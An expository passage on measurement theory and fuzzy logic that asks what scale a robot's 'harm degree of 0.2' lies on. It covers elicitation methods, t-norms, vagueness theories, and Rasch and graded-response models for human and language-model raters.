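Chameau and Santamarina (1987), in *Membership Functions I*, compared four ways of obtaining membership degrees by giving questionnaires on technical and everyday topics to 22 professors and graduate students. In the four methods, people estimate a point, estimate an interval, draw examples of the whole curve or compare pairs. In a companion paper on the same questionnaires, *Membership Functions II*, Santamarina and Chameau (1987) report that the difficulty of a concept, the imprecision of the answers and the shape of the membership function were clearly related. This suggests that degrees for a hard concept like harm may be less precise than those for height.

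### Asking how many times as harmful

A ranking of steps cannot show whether a person compares outcomes by subtraction or by division. If the engineer finds the step from foot to wrist equal to the step from wrist to death, the degrees 0.2, 0.6 and 1 express this as equal differences, and the degrees 0.04, 0.2 and 1 express it as equal ratios, since each is five times the one before. Both fit because, as Rapoport and colleagues explain, taking logarithms turns any set of ratios into differences, and exponentiating does the reverse. Exact arrow positions can help decide between the two. The researchers read an arrow three quarters of the way toward a spinner as a difference of 0.5 in one model and as a ratio of 3 in the other. The difference model predicted the students' answers better, and its degrees were more stable between sessions.

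Another approach is to ask directly how many times as harmful one outcome is as another. Marchant gave conditions under which such answers yield a ratio scale, and Dutta, García-Zamora and colleagues (2025), in *Building Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Membership Function*, restate them. Let ρ(x|y) be the engineer's answer for x compared with y. The first condition is that the order of two outcomes does not depend on which third outcome serves as the reference. The second is that the answers multiply:

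ρ(x|z) = ρ(x|y) · ρ(y|z)

If a wrist is 3 times as harmful as a foot and a death is 2 times as harmful as a wrist, a death must be 6 times as harmful as a foot. An engineer who answers 5 violates the condition. If both conditions hold, one picks any reference outcome w with some harm and divides each ρ(x|w) by the largest of these values. The result is a membership function whose ratios match the engineer's answers and whose largest value is 1.

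Dutta and colleagues build on this theorem with a deck of blank cards. The decision maker puts the cases in order and inserts cards between neighbours to show how far apart they are. No cards means the smallest difference, which counts as one unit, and each card adds another unit. The robot's engineer might put no cards between no harm and a scraped wall, none between the wall and a bruised foot, three between the foot and a broken wrist, and three between the wrist and a death. The steps are then 1, 1, 4 and 4. Adding them up from zero and dividing by 10 gives 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, which are the designers' numbers.

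The analyst then shows the decision maker a table of the ratios between the degrees, and the decision maker can correct any that seem wrong. If any are corrected, the analyst computes the numbers of cards that best fit the corrections and asks again. When unsure about a gap, the decision maker can also give a range of cards, which makes the degrees of outcomes on both sides of the gap uncertain. If the engineer would accept from three to five cards between the foot and the wrist, the foot's degree ranges from 0.17 to 0.20 and the wrist's from 0.60 to 0.67.

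The method aims at a ratio scale, but the cards represent differences, so the ratios depend on the decision to start adding at zero. Dutta and colleagues assume that the lowest case has a very small positive degree, which they set to 0 for the calculation, and that the highest has degree 1. If the engineer had left out the harmless outcome and started at the scraped wall, the same cards would have made a broken wrist 5 times as harmful as a bruised foot, instead of 3 times. The engineer can object to the ratios in the table, but may be inclined to agree with a 3 that is already on the screen.

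It is also unclear whether people can judge ratios at all. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978), in *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison*, asked 23 undergraduates to compare how likeable two people would be, given an adjective for each, such as "sincere" or "cruel". The students judged the difference in one task and the ratio in another. Ranking pairs by their actual differences gives a different order from ranking them by their ratios. For example, 7 and 5 have a greater difference than 2 and 1, but a smaller ratio. The students' answers put the pairs in nearly the same order in both tasks, as if they had made the same judgment each time.

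The psychologist Warren Torgerson had argued in 1961 that if people make only one kind of comparison, calling it a ratio or a difference is a "decision, not a discovery". Hagerty and Birnbaum could learn more because they also asked students to compare pairs of pairs, for example by judging the ratio of one difference to another. A single set of values explained all six of their tasks if the students always compared two people by subtraction, but could compare two differences by either subtraction or division. Treating the "ratios" as real ratios could not explain all six.

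Marchant's conditions would not reveal this problem. Suppose the engineer compares harms by subtraction, on values of 0.2 for a foot, 0.6 for a wrist and 1 for a death, but reports each step of 0.4 as "3 times". The engineer then calls a wrist 3 times as harmful as a foot, a death 3 times as harmful as a wrist, and a death 9 times as harmful as a foot. These answers are consistent, because 3 times 3 is 9. But the theorem turns them into degrees of 0.11, 0.33 and 1, which don't match the values the engineer compared. Something similar happened in an experiment that Hagerty and Birnbaum describe, in which people judged the ratio of one city's "easterliness" to another's. The ratio model fitted the answers well, but the mental maps it produced were exponentially distorted, and the distortion depended on whether people judged easterliness or westerliness.

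These results may not carry over fully to harm. Birnbaum and his colleague Clairice Veit proposed that people fall back on subtraction when there is no well-defined zero, and harm seems to have one. The designers can also ask a safer question, namely how many times greater the step from no harm to a broken wrist is than the step from no harm to a bruised foot. This ratio of differences has a definite value even on an interval scale, and the students seemed able to judge ratios of this kind.

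### Found and stipulated endpoints

The only renumbering ax + b that keeps both 0 and 1 in place is x itself, so an interval scale whose two ends are tied to real cases can't be renumbered, just as a count can't. Much of the disagreement about scale types is therefore about whether the meaning of the word fixes the ends or the designers chose them.

Suppose three companies question the same engineer about the same outcomes, and the engineer finds a fire that kills several people as far above one death as one death is above no harm. The companies choose different ends:

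| Outcome | No harm is 0, death is 1 | No harm is 0, fatal fire is 1 | Scraped wall is 0, death is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped wall | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Bruised foot | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Broken wrist | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| Death | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three columns represent the engineer's judgements correctly. A robot that never does anything as harmful as bruising a foot has a bound of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.11, depending on which company sells it. Once a company names its reference cases, though, the manager can work out what its number means. In the first column, 0.2 means that the step from no harm to a bruised foot is one fifth of the step from no harm to a death, and anyone can work out the same fact from the second column. Norwich and Türksen made a related proposal to replace the membership function with one derived from it that is on an absolute scale.

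Stipulated ends therefore cause no problem if the company publishes them and the steps between them are real. Ends taken from the meaning of the word would be better in one way, because companies would not have to agree on them, but they can change what the degrees measure. In the wooden man experiment, the right end of the line stood for everyone who was definitely tall. By the same rule, an engineer would probably put a broken wrist at the right end for "harmful", because it is a perfectly clear case of harm, and a death could not go any further. The degrees would then express how clearly an outcome counts as harmful, and could not show that a death is worse than a broken wrist. The robot's designers gave the wrist 0.6, so their 1 must mean something closer to "as harmful as a death", which is an end they stipulated.

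People's ratings do not reliably reach the ends of the scale either. In *On the direct scaling approach of eliciting aggregated fuzzy information*, Gediga, Düntsch and Adams-Webber (2004) had students use a slider from 0% to 100% to rate how well various shapes matched a circle. Among the 60 students in the first group, the circle itself averaged only 90%, a straight line 13%, and the flattest ellipse 28%. If we rescale the ratings so that the line is 0 and the circle is 1, the ellipse's degree falls from 0.28 to 0.19. A proof that something stays "below 0.2" would then rule out the ellipse on the raw scale but allow it on the rescaled one, even though the students' answers are the same.

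### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell would say that most of this discussion skips an earlier question, which is whether the attribute is quantitative at all. In Michell's view, that is an empirical hypothesis that could be false, and asking people for numbers does not test it. An engineer will mark a point on a line to rate how harmful an outcome is, but would also do so for how honest a triangle is, even though that rating is meaningless. Michell looked through 44 psychology books that define measurement and found that 39 describe it as assigning something like numbers to things by some rule, a definition the engineer's ratings meet once someone has explained how to use the line. None of the 44 came close to the definition used in physics, where measuring means finding the ratio of a magnitude to a unit of the same attribute.

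This objection is a strong one against direct ratings, including the robot designers' original list of five numbers. It has less force against comparisons of steps, because those answers can contradict each other in ways a researcher would notice. Suppose the engineer judges the step from a bruised foot to a broken wrist larger than the step from a cut hand to a burn, and the step from the wrist to a death larger than the step from the burn to a lost finger. If the engineer then judges the whole step from foot to death smaller than the step from cut hand to lost finger, no assignment of numbers can fit the answers. The subjects in the experiments on probability words could have contradicted themselves in this way, but mostly they did not.

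Michell accepts this kind of evidence. He points out that the evidence that temperature and density are quantitative is entirely indirect, because no operation adds two temperatures the way laying rods end to end adds two lengths. This also weakens the argument that, because nobody can combine degrees of membership, membership has no additive structure. He is stricter about some other conditions. For instance, no experiment can directly test whether a quantity is continuous. The same is true of the Archimedean condition on steps, since a finite number of answers cannot show that a series of equal steps would never end.

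The success with probability words does not show that harm is quantitative too. Each spinner's chance depended on the coloured share of its area, so the experimenters could space the chances evenly. Injuries, damaged walls and embarrassing disclosures have no common physical scale. Sancho-Royo and Verdegay say we cannot assume that a membership function exists for attributes like this, which nobody can measure directly. The designers could look for one by showing the engineer all 15 pairs of six outcomes and checking whether the judged differences in harm add up. They would have to test each engineer separately, since people who each pass may still disagree about how large the differences are.

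## Degrees fixed by counting or by a fuzzy logic

Instead of asking people to compare steps, the company could ask a hundred people who work in the building whether a bruised foot is harmful, yes or no, and set the harm degree at 0.2 if 20 say yes. A share of people has no unit, so its number can't be replaced with another. Squaring 0.2, for example, gives 0.04, which would mean that 4 people in a hundred said yes, and that is false. Degrees obtained by counting are therefore on an absolute scale. Logicians can also reach an absolute scale by requiring the degrees to obey fixed rules for "and", "or" and "not", because some rules allow only one set of numbers.

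### Counting people

Suppose the hundred people agree on how the outcomes rank in badness and differ only in how bad an outcome has to be before they call it harmful. Ten start at a scraped wall, ten more at a bruised foot, and the other eighty at a broken wrist. The degrees are then 0 for no harm, 0.1 for the scraped wall, 0.2 for the bruised foot, and 1 for both the broken wrist and death, because everyone calls those two harmful. The 0.2 is the share of people who call a bruised foot harmful, not a grade of its severity. The designers' original 0.6 for a broken wrist could be such a share only if four people in ten denied that breaking somebody's wrist is harmful.

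The share also depends on who answers. In a rugby club, it might be 0.05 for the same bruise. Even with the people fixed, somebody has to decide what to count. *Fuzzy Logic and Supervaluationism* (Bradley, 2007) includes the example of Russia, which by land mass belongs to the set of European countries to degree 0.23191 and to the set of Asian countries to degree 0.76809. By population, the European degree would be well over one half. The land and population shares are both on an absolute scale, and Bradley treats the choice between them as a question of modelling.

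If the company proves a bound of 0.2 on this reading, the robot never does anything in the model that a fifth or more of the panel would call harmful. That could help the manager predict complaints. The bound also limits severity if all the panel members rank the outcomes the same way, because everything below 0.2 is less harmful than a bruised foot. But suppose the robot reads a medical label aloud, and 15 people consider this worse than a broken wrist while the other 85 see no harm in it. The disclosure gets 0.15 and satisfies the bound.

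A statistician could use the same poll in reverse, to measure how well each outcome explains a report that the robot did something harmful. A person would say "harmful" with probability 0.2 after a bruised foot and with probability 1 after a broken wrist. Taken as a function of the outcome, these numbers are likelihoods. Cattaneo argues in *The likelihood interpretation as the foundation of fuzzy set theory* that this is a very natural reading of membership degrees, but warns that the connection between likelihood and probability can mislead. Likelihoods matter only up to a constant factor, so they form a ratio scale. We can therefore say that a broken wrist explains the report five times as well as a bruised foot does, but this doesn't make it five times as harmful.

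### Counting ways to draw the line

One can count ways of using the word instead of counting people. In Kit Fine's supervaluation theory, a vague sentence has no truth value if it is true on some acceptable sharpenings, or ways of making it precise, and false on others. *Measurement of Vague Predicates* (Katz, 2013) fills this gap by defining a sentence's degree of truth as the proportion of acceptable sharpenings on which it is true. If there are ten acceptable places to draw the line for "harmful", and a bruised foot counts as harmful on two of them, then "a bruised foot is harmful" is true to degree 0.2. A broken wrist and a death presumably count as harmful on all ten, so they again tie at 1.

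Katz intends this to work for any vague word, including "wicked", while admitting that "wicked to the degree 0.43" sounds very strange. With ten sharpenings, we can calculate the degree by simple division. But a line can usually fall anywhere in a range, which leaves infinitely many sharpenings to weigh. Suppose a bruise may start to count as harmful at any width from 20 to 40 millimetres. A 24-millimetre bruise is on the harmful side of the lines from 20 to 24, which make up 4 of the 20 millimetres, so its degree is 0.2. If we measure bruises by area instead, which grows with the square of the width, the same lines make up 176 of 1,200 units, and the same bruise has a degree of 0.15. The scale is absolute only once somebody has chosen how to weigh the sharpenings, and nothing in the meaning of "harmful" makes width a better choice than area.

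Katz also defines a relative degree, which works like a conditional probability. Suppose a sprained ankle is harmful on five of the ten sharpenings, including the two on which a bruised foot is harmful. If we assume that the ankle is harmful, only those five remain, and the foot's degree rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If we assume instead that the foot is harmful, the ankle's degree rises from 0.5 to 1. Katz says in this case that the foot's being harmful "forces" the ankle's being harmful.

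Degrees of this kind don't fit any logic that calculates the degree of a compound sentence from the degrees of its parts. "A bruised foot is harmful" has degree 0.2 and "a bruised foot is not harmful" has degree 0.8. No sharpening makes both true, so their conjunction has degree 0. But if a dislocated finger is harmful on eight of the ten sharpenings, including the two on which the foot is harmful, then "the foot and the finger are both harmful" has degree 0.2, even though its parts also have degrees 0.2 and 0.8. In *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008), Williams (2011) prefers degrees based on sharpenings for this sort of reason. Smith defends a fuzzy theory on which some explicit contradictions deserve intermediate confidence, which Williams finds implausible.

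### Renumberings that preserve a logic

Fuzzy logicians calculate the degree of a compound sentence from the degrees of its parts. Their rules for "and" are called t-norms. *Triangular norms. Position paper I* (Klement, Mesiar and Pap, 2004) lists four requirements for a t-norm. The order of the two parts must not matter, and with three parts the grouping must not matter. Raising the degree of one part must never lower the degree of the compound. When one part is fully true, the compound must have the degree of the other part. The rules for "or", called t-conorms, meet the same requirements, except that the compound must have the degree of the other part when one part is fully false.

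Uncountably many t-norms meet these requirements. Three of them are the basis of the best-known fuzzy logics:

| Logic | "A and B" | "A or B" | Renumberings that preserve the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the smaller of x and y | the larger of x and y | every increasing one from 0–1 onto 0–1 |
| Product | xy | the larger of x and y | x to any fixed positive power |
| Łukasiewicz | x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative | x + y, or 1 if that exceeds 1 | only x itself |

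A renumbering preserves a rule if applying the rule and then renumbering gives the same result as renumbering first and then applying the rule. Suppose we square the harm degrees, so that the bruised foot goes from 0.2 to 0.04 and the broken wrist from 0.6 to 0.36. In Gödel logic, the degree of "both are harmful" goes from 0.2 to its square, 0.04. In product logic, it goes from 0.12 to 0.0144, which is also the square. But in Łukasiewicz logic, "the foot or the wrist is harmful" starts at 0.8, whose square is 0.64, while applying the rule to the squared degrees gives 0.40.

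The other renumberings fail in Łukasiewicz logic too, not just squaring. Let h be the new number for 0.5. When A has degree 0.5, "A or A" has degree 1, so h + h must be at least 1, and "A and A" has degree 0, so h + h − 1 must be at most 0. Therefore h is 0.5. Since 0.25 and 0.25 combine under "or" to 0.5, the new number for 0.25 must be half of 0.5, which is 0.25 again. Repeating the argument shows that 0.125, 0.0625 and so on, along with all their sums, also stay the same. The numbers in between must then stay the same too, because the renumbering keeps the order.

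Product logic lies between the other two in how tightly it fixes degrees. It preserves statements about how many times a degree must be combined with itself by "and" to reach another. For example, if A has degree 0.6, "A and A" has degree 0.36, and this relation still holds when every degree is raised to the same positive power. The claim that a broken wrist is three times as harmful as a bruised foot does not survive that change. If the designers also replace the "or" in the table with x + y − xy, the t-conorm that mirrors the product, the only rescaling that preserves both rules is the one that leaves every degree unchanged.

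The designers can therefore make the proved 0.2 as rigid or flexible as they like by choosing a logic, without examining any more injuries.

### "Harmful to degree 0.2" and "safe to degree 0.8"

Zadeh's rule for "not" subtracts the degree from 1. If the designers add it to Gödel's rules for "and" and "or", any renumbering that sends x to y must also send 1 − x to 1 − y. This fixes 0.5, because 1 − 0.5 is 0.5. Degrees below 0.5 can still change freely, as long as those above 0.5 change as their mirror image. The bruised foot's degree could go from 0.2 to 0.01 or to 0.49, in which case 0.8 would go to 0.99 or to 0.51 respectively. "Harm degree below 0.5" is therefore meaningful, because it says that "harmful" is less true of the outcome than "not harmful" is. "Harm degree below 0.2" still depends on the numbering, unless it refers back to a particular case.

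A harm degree below 0.2 is equivalent to a safety degree above 0.8 only if "safe" means "not harmful" and "not" means 1 − x. The company would need both assumptions to advertise its robot as "always more than 0.8 safe" on the basis of its harm degree. Klement and colleagues call a rule for "not" a "strong negation" if it is continuous and strictly decreasing, exchanges 0 and 1, and returns the original degree when applied twice. Many such rules exist, and each can be obtained from 1 − x by renumbering the degrees. For a harm degree of 0.2, the rule √(1 − x²) gives a safety degree of 0.98, while (1 − √x)² gives 0.31. Both rules work as consistently as 1 − x with the smaller and the larger of two degrees. Gödel's negation, which is not strong, gives "not A" a degree of 0 whenever A has any degree above 0, so a robot that bruises a foot would have a safety degree of 0.

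"Safe" is also probably not just the negation of "harmful". Katz distinguishes contradictories like "healthy" and "ill", one of which always applies, from contraries like "tall" and "short", which leave room for people of average height. A heavy parcel that falls just past somebody's head harms nobody, but few people would call the delivery safe.

### Degrees from comparisons of truth

Łukasiewicz logic leaves no freedom to renumber, but someone still has to show that the degrees obey it. Marrano (2016), in *Truth from Comparison*, applies the method of measurement theory to this problem. The starting point is a relation, "no more true than", between sentences, including compound ones. It has to meet three conditions:

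- The relation is transitive, every sentence is no more true than itself, and replacing part of a sentence with something equally true leaves the whole sentence equally true.
- Every theorem of the chosen logic is as true as a sentence can be.
- "If A, then B" is as true as a sentence can be exactly when A is no more true than B.

Marrano proves that in Łukasiewicz logic, if contradictions are less true than tautologies, at least one assignment of degrees from 0 to 1 agrees with the comparisons and obeys the rules for the connectives. If every pair of sentences is comparable, there is exactly one such assignment. If some pairs are not, there can be several, one for each way of completing the comparisons. Similarly, an engineer who cannot rank two injuries gets a family of functions.

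Even a unique assignment can lose information, because it may give two sentences the same number although one is truer. Marrano rules this out with an Archimedean condition. If A is at all truer than a contradiction, joining enough copies of A with Łukasiewicz's "or" must produce a sentence at least as true as any given sentence. If "a scraped wall is harmful" were slightly true but violated this condition, its degree would be 0, the same as for no harm, so a proof that the degree of harm is always 0 would not rule out scraped walls.

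For Gödel logic, the comparisons determine the degrees only up to an increasing renumbering that keeps 0 and 1 fixed. Marrano concludes that Łukasiewicz logic makes essential use of the real numbers, while Gödel logic depends only on the order of the sentences.

The difference comes from the comparisons of compound sentences. Let A be "a bruised foot is harmful", and suppose somebody judges "A or A or A or A" to be exactly as true as "not A". In Łukasiewicz logic, four times A's degree then equals 1 minus A's degree, so the degree is 0.2. This sort of judgement would justify 0.2 rather than 0.19, but English speakers have no opinion about it. In ordinary English, repeating A with "or" in between doesn't make the claim any truer, and Gödel's "or" works the same way. The theorem is correct, but using it to justify a number requires justifying judgements about an "or" that ordinary speakers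 don't use.

Marrano acknowledges that the conditions are axioms for "more or less true" only after a commitment to a particular logic, and that the investigation does not remove the need to choose one. Engineers often define technical terms, and the designers are free to adopt Łukasiewicz's "or" as one. But then the precision of 0.2 comes from their definition, and the building manager learns nothing more about bruised feet from it.

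### The Archimedean axiom and the union of a set with itself

One could treat the union of fuzzy sets as the counterpart of putting weights together in one pan of a balance. Measurement theory then gives conditions under which adding and multiplying membership degrees makes sense. The decisive condition is again the Archimedean axiom, which Narens and Luce trace back to the Greek mathematicians. For membership, it requires that combining any degree above 0 with itself by union enough times gives a degree higher than any given degree below 1, just as enough pebbles outweigh any boulder.

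Starting from 0.2, the three rules for "or" behave very differently:

| Rule for "or" | One copy | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger of x and y | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x + y − xy | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| x + y, up to 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

In the top row the degree never grows, so the Archimedean axiom fails and the degrees give only an order. In the middle row the degree approaches 1 without reaching it. Taking −log(1 − x) turns unions of these degrees into sums, but the transformed numbers have no upper bound to serve as a natural unit, so they form a ratio scale. In the bottom row, five copies of 0.2 reach 1 exactly, so 1 serves as a natural unit and the scale is absolute. The Archimedean axiom and the natural bound are both claims about membership, and the designers would have to test them or argue for them as norms before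 using the numbers.

Marchant reaches a very different conclusion, that within measurement theory only the larger of two degrees can represent union and only the smaller can represent intersection, whatever the type of scale. On this view, judged steps can still supply an interval scale of harm, but adding degrees does not form a union.

The two positions disagree about whether a union of fuzzy sets should obey the ordinary laws of sets. Under those laws, the union of a set with itself is the same set, so an outcome belongs to "harmful or harmful" exactly as much as to "harmful". Klement and colleagues note that taking the smaller of two degrees is the only t-norm that leaves every degree unchanged when it is combined with itself, and taking the larger is the only such t-conorm. Requiring "and" to distribute over "or", and "or" over "and", forces the same two rules. Anyone who insists on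 these laws has to reject the Archimedean axiom, which requires repeated unions to grow.

An injury that is painful to degree 0.4 and disfiguring to degree 0.4 may well fit "painful or disfiguring" better than it fits either word alone. Adding the degrees gives 0.8 for "painful or disfiguring", while taking the larger degree gives only 0.4. But the result of a t-conorm depends only on the two degrees, so a t-conorm that gives 0.8 to "painful or disfiguring" also gives 0.8 to "painful or painful". If we count sharpenings instead, and the injury is not both painful and disfiguring on any of them, "painful or disfiguring" gets 0.8 while "painful or painful" stays at 0.4.

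Using the larger degree for "or" and the smaller for "and" also has a drawback. With Zadeh's "not", "a bruised foot is harmful and not harmful" has degree 0.2, which Weatherson found hard to accept. Łukasiewicz's rules give that sentence degree 0, but they also give 0 to "a bruised foot is harmful and harmful". Klement and colleagues point out that no choice of t-norm, t-conorm and negation on the numbers from 0 to 1 satisfies all the laws of classical logic.

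Bilgiç doubts that the Archimedean axiom is valid for fuzzy sets and connects the issue to the type of vagueness that fuzzy set theory models. For a single word such as "harmful", Marchant's side has the better case, because repeating the word does not make an outcome more harmful. If the company wants an additive scale, it needs an operation on the harms themselves, such as combining two injuries to one person. The handbook chapter *Measurement of Membership Functions* also emphasizes that different interpretations of a membership degree call for different ways of eliciting it. A poll supports a degree defined as the share of people who call an outcome harmful, while judgments of the steps between degrees of harm support an interval scale, so the designers need evidence that matches the kind of number they claim.

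### Keefe's objection and two replies

Logicians have worried for decades that degrees of truth are too exact for vague words. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) traces the phrase "artificial precision" to the philosopher Susan Haack, who complained in 1979 that fuzzy logic requires a man of 5 feet 10 to be tall to degree 0.6 rather than, say, 0.5. Rosanna Keefe, whom the paper quotes, asks what could settle that a coat is red to degree 0.322 and not 0.321. Speakers' use of "red" does not seem to determine this, and it is hard to see what else could.

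Defenders of degrees often reply that the third decimal place is not meant seriously. Roy Cook holds that the numbers model real degrees of truth, but that small differences between them are often artefacts of the model. Keefe answers that the rules for the connectives commit these theorists to unique values. Keefe is right about Łukasiewicz logic, where no renumbering is admissible and even the smallest difference is meaningful. Marrano shows that Cook's position is also unstable with weaker rules. If negation is 1 − x, an admissible renumbering can change 0.51 to 0.99, but not 0.49 to 0.51. Under these rules, whether a difference is real or an artefact does not depend on its size.

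Keefe also objects that numbers assigned to "tall" would only be another measure of height. The robot's designers would welcome a corresponding measure of harm, since the manager wants to measure how bad the outcomes are. But there is no existing instrument that measures harm the way a ruler measures height.

Smith replies with a view he calls fuzzy plurivaluationism. He accepts that how people use a word does not single out one assignment of degrees. Many assignments are acceptable, and all are equally correct interpretations of the word. A bruised foot might be harmful to degree 0.15 on one and 0.25 on another, and there is no further fact about which is right. Fermüller (2010), reviewing *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, considers this part of the theory as essential as Smith's definition of vagueness. Without it, the theory would face the objection that "Peter is a rather nice guy" can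 hardly mean that he is nice to degree 0.873.

Keefe's question then applies to the limits of the acceptable range, where we can ask what makes 0.15 acceptable and 0.14 not. According to Williams, Smith argues that "acceptable interpretation" is not itself vague, although it too may have several acceptable interpretations. Williams objects that a full theory of what words mean has to use ordinary vague vocabulary as well as this technical term. Smith's proposal is still an improvement in practice, because a designer can defend "somewhere around 0.15 to 0.25" more easily than 0.2, even if the ends of the range are rough.

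On Marrano's view, speakers compare sentences, finding "Italy is shaped like a boot" truer than "France is shaped like a boot", and real numbers are a convenient way to record these rankings and calculate with them. A degree of 0.7 encodes a sentence's relations to all the other sentences under consideration, and does not describe the sentence by itself. This answers Keefe well if the logic is Gödel's, where only the order of degrees matters and any two numbers in the same order could replace 0.322 and 0.321. It works less well for Łukasiewicz logic if all sentences are comparable, because the comparisons then fix every decimal place. Keefe can then ask what settles that four copies of "a bruised foot is harmful", joined by "or", are exactly as true as that sentence's negation.

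Smith could not adopt the purely ordinal version either, because his theory needs distances between degrees. In that theory, a word is vague if cases that are very similar in the relevant respects are also very similar in how true it is to apply the word to them. An increasing renumbering can move two nearly identical bruises from 0.49 and 0.51 to 0.1 and 0.9, so it does not preserve similarity in truth. Smith therefore has the harder task of explaining where the distances come from.

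The two replies have different consequences for the building manager's proved bound. If one acceptable assignment gives an outcome a harm degree of 0.18 and another gives it 0.22, then "its harm degree is below 0.2" is true on the first and false on the second, and on Smith's theory no fact settles whether the degree is below 0.2. "It is less harmful than a bruised foot" can still be true on every acceptable assignment, because the foot's degree may shift along with the outcome's. On Marrano's reading with Gödel's rules, the 0.2 bound means only that the outcome is less harmful than a bruised foot.

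## What harm ratings by people and language models support

A company with thousands of incident reports will probably give raters a form, train a classifier, or instruct a language model to produce a number, rather than question an engineer about pairs of steps for each report. Researchers call a language model in this role a judge. Suppose the robot's designers ask raters to mark every incident from 0 ("not harmful") to 10 ("extremely harmful"). The type of scale then depends on how the designers turn these marks into harm degrees.

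### Dividing the mark by the top of the form

The simplest way to turn a rating into a membership degree is to divide it by the top of the scale. If an expert marks m on a scale from 0 to n, the degree is m/n, so 7 out of 10 becomes 0.7. Lorkowski and Kreinovich, in *Likert-Scale Fuzzy Uncertainty from a Traditional Decision Making Viewpoint*, describe this as one of the usual ways to get membership degrees. The designers' original five numbers could have come from a form like this, with marks of 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10.

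The m/n rule treats the steps between neighbouring marks as equal. But a rater only has to decide where one mark ends and the next begins, and these thresholds can lie anywhere. Lorkowski and Kreinovich work out where a rational person would put them if all cases with the same mark led to the same decision. In their model, the slope of the membership function is proportional to the cube root of the product of the frequency of cases at that point and the loss from treating one case like a slightly different one.

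Suppose incidents in the lower half of the severity range are eight times as common as those in the upper half, and mistakes are equally serious across the range. The degree then rises twice as fast in the lower half as in the upper half, and an outcome in the middle of the range gets 0.67 instead of 0.5. This result describes an ideal rater, and real raters may behave differently. It is still a reason to expect uneven steps, because an ideal rater judging a robot that scrapes many walls and kills nobody would use most of the form for minor harms.

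A classifier usually learns from yes-or-no labels and outputs the probability that the label would be "yes". If it is accurate, its output is like the result of a poll and does not measure how severe the harm is. It is easy to confuse such a probability with a measure of degree. For example, *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) uses a classifier's probability that a text implies a claim as a measure of how strongly the text supports it. A text that clearly supports the claim, but only mildly, could score close to 1.

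### The Rasch model

Statisticians can estimate the thresholds from the ratings instead of assuming that they are evenly spaced. A standard tool for this is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply a version for several raters and several questions to hateful comments. For harm, the formula would be

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

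Here Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives an outcome the mark k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower mark. The outcome's harmfulness is θ. The question's difficulty is δ, which is higher for "Could this have killed someone?" than for "Was this unpleasant?" The rater's severity is α, which is how much harm the rater requires before giving a higher mark. The threshold between the two marks is τₖ. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) propose the same model for ranking language models in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, and note that it does not assume equally spaced thresholds.

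Suppose a form has marks from 0 to 4, the thresholds are at −3, −1, 0 and 4 logits, and δ and α are both 0. Outcomes at 0.1 and 3.9 logits will both get the mark 3 more often than any other, and the m/n rule turns that mark into 0.75. Outcomes at −1.1 and −0.9 logits are almost equally harmful, but their most likely marks are 1 and 2, which the rule turns into 0.25 and 0.5.

The model yields an interval scale because the rater, the question and the threshold cancel out when we compare two outcomes. Suppose a rater's odds of choosing "moderately harmful" over "slightly harmful" are 1 to 4 for a bruised foot and 1 to 1 for a sprained ankle. The ankle is then log 4, or about 1.39 logits, above the foot. If a stricter rater's odds for the foot are 1 to 16, then under the model that rater's odds for the ankle must be 1 to 4, which gives the same distance. The zero is arbitrary, since adding a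 constant to every θ and every δ changes no prediction.

Sachdeva and Boudol call this requirement invariance. In the Rasch tradition, if ratings violate it, researchers should question the form or the raters rather than change the formula. This makes the model stricter than the m/n rule, which accepts any marks.

Michell and other critics from measurement theory doubt that a good fit shows that an attribute is quantitative. One problem is that exponentiating turns these differences into ratios, as it does with judged steps. The same ratings then fit a formula that multiplies and divides, in which the ankle is 4 times as harmful as the foot instead of 1.39 units more harmful. Other increasing renumberings of θ also work if we change the formula to match. The ratings therefore determine an interval scale only if we have already chosen the additive formula.

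Another problem is that the distances come from the raters' inconsistency. If raters became so precise that they never gave the foot as high a mark as the ankle, the odds would go to zero or infinity and the data would only rank the two injuries. Strangely, better judgement would give us less information about distance. Still, the distances found with one rater could have disagreed with those found with another, so a good fit is stronger evidence than a ranking.

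A logit scale also has no lowest or highest value, so the designers have to choose which points on it count as 0 and 1 before they can quote a harm degree of 0.2.

### The graded response model

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a related model that the psychologist Fumiko Samejima introduced in 1969. It describes the probability that a rater gives the mark k or higher:

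P(mark ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

The threshold bₖ is the point where the rater is as likely as not to give a mark of at least k. These thresholds always rise with k, because any outcome with a mark of at least 3 also has a mark of at least 2. Rasch thresholds are based only on comparisons between neighbouring marks, so they do not always rise with k.

The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the ratings from a rater or a set of instructions change with differences between outcomes. Rasch-type models assume that discrimination is the same everywhere, which Choi and colleagues consider restrictive. If it varies, two raters can disagree about the distance between two outcomes in logits, but they must still agree on the ratios between distances. The researchers fix the unit by assuming that θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A zero on their scale is therefore an average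 case in the collection, not a case with none of the attribute.

Seven language models from 2024 and 2025 rated summaries, conversations and images that people had also rated. For the coherence of summaries, all seven models' estimates of θ rose with people's marks, so they broadly agreed with people about the order. However, the gap between the summaries with the highest and lowest marks was between 0.98 and 1.66 times as wide for the models as for people. For the quality of edited images, the models' estimates sometimes fell as people's marks rose, so even the order was wrong. Agreement on text was also loose, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.5 for individual cases.

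### Hateful comments

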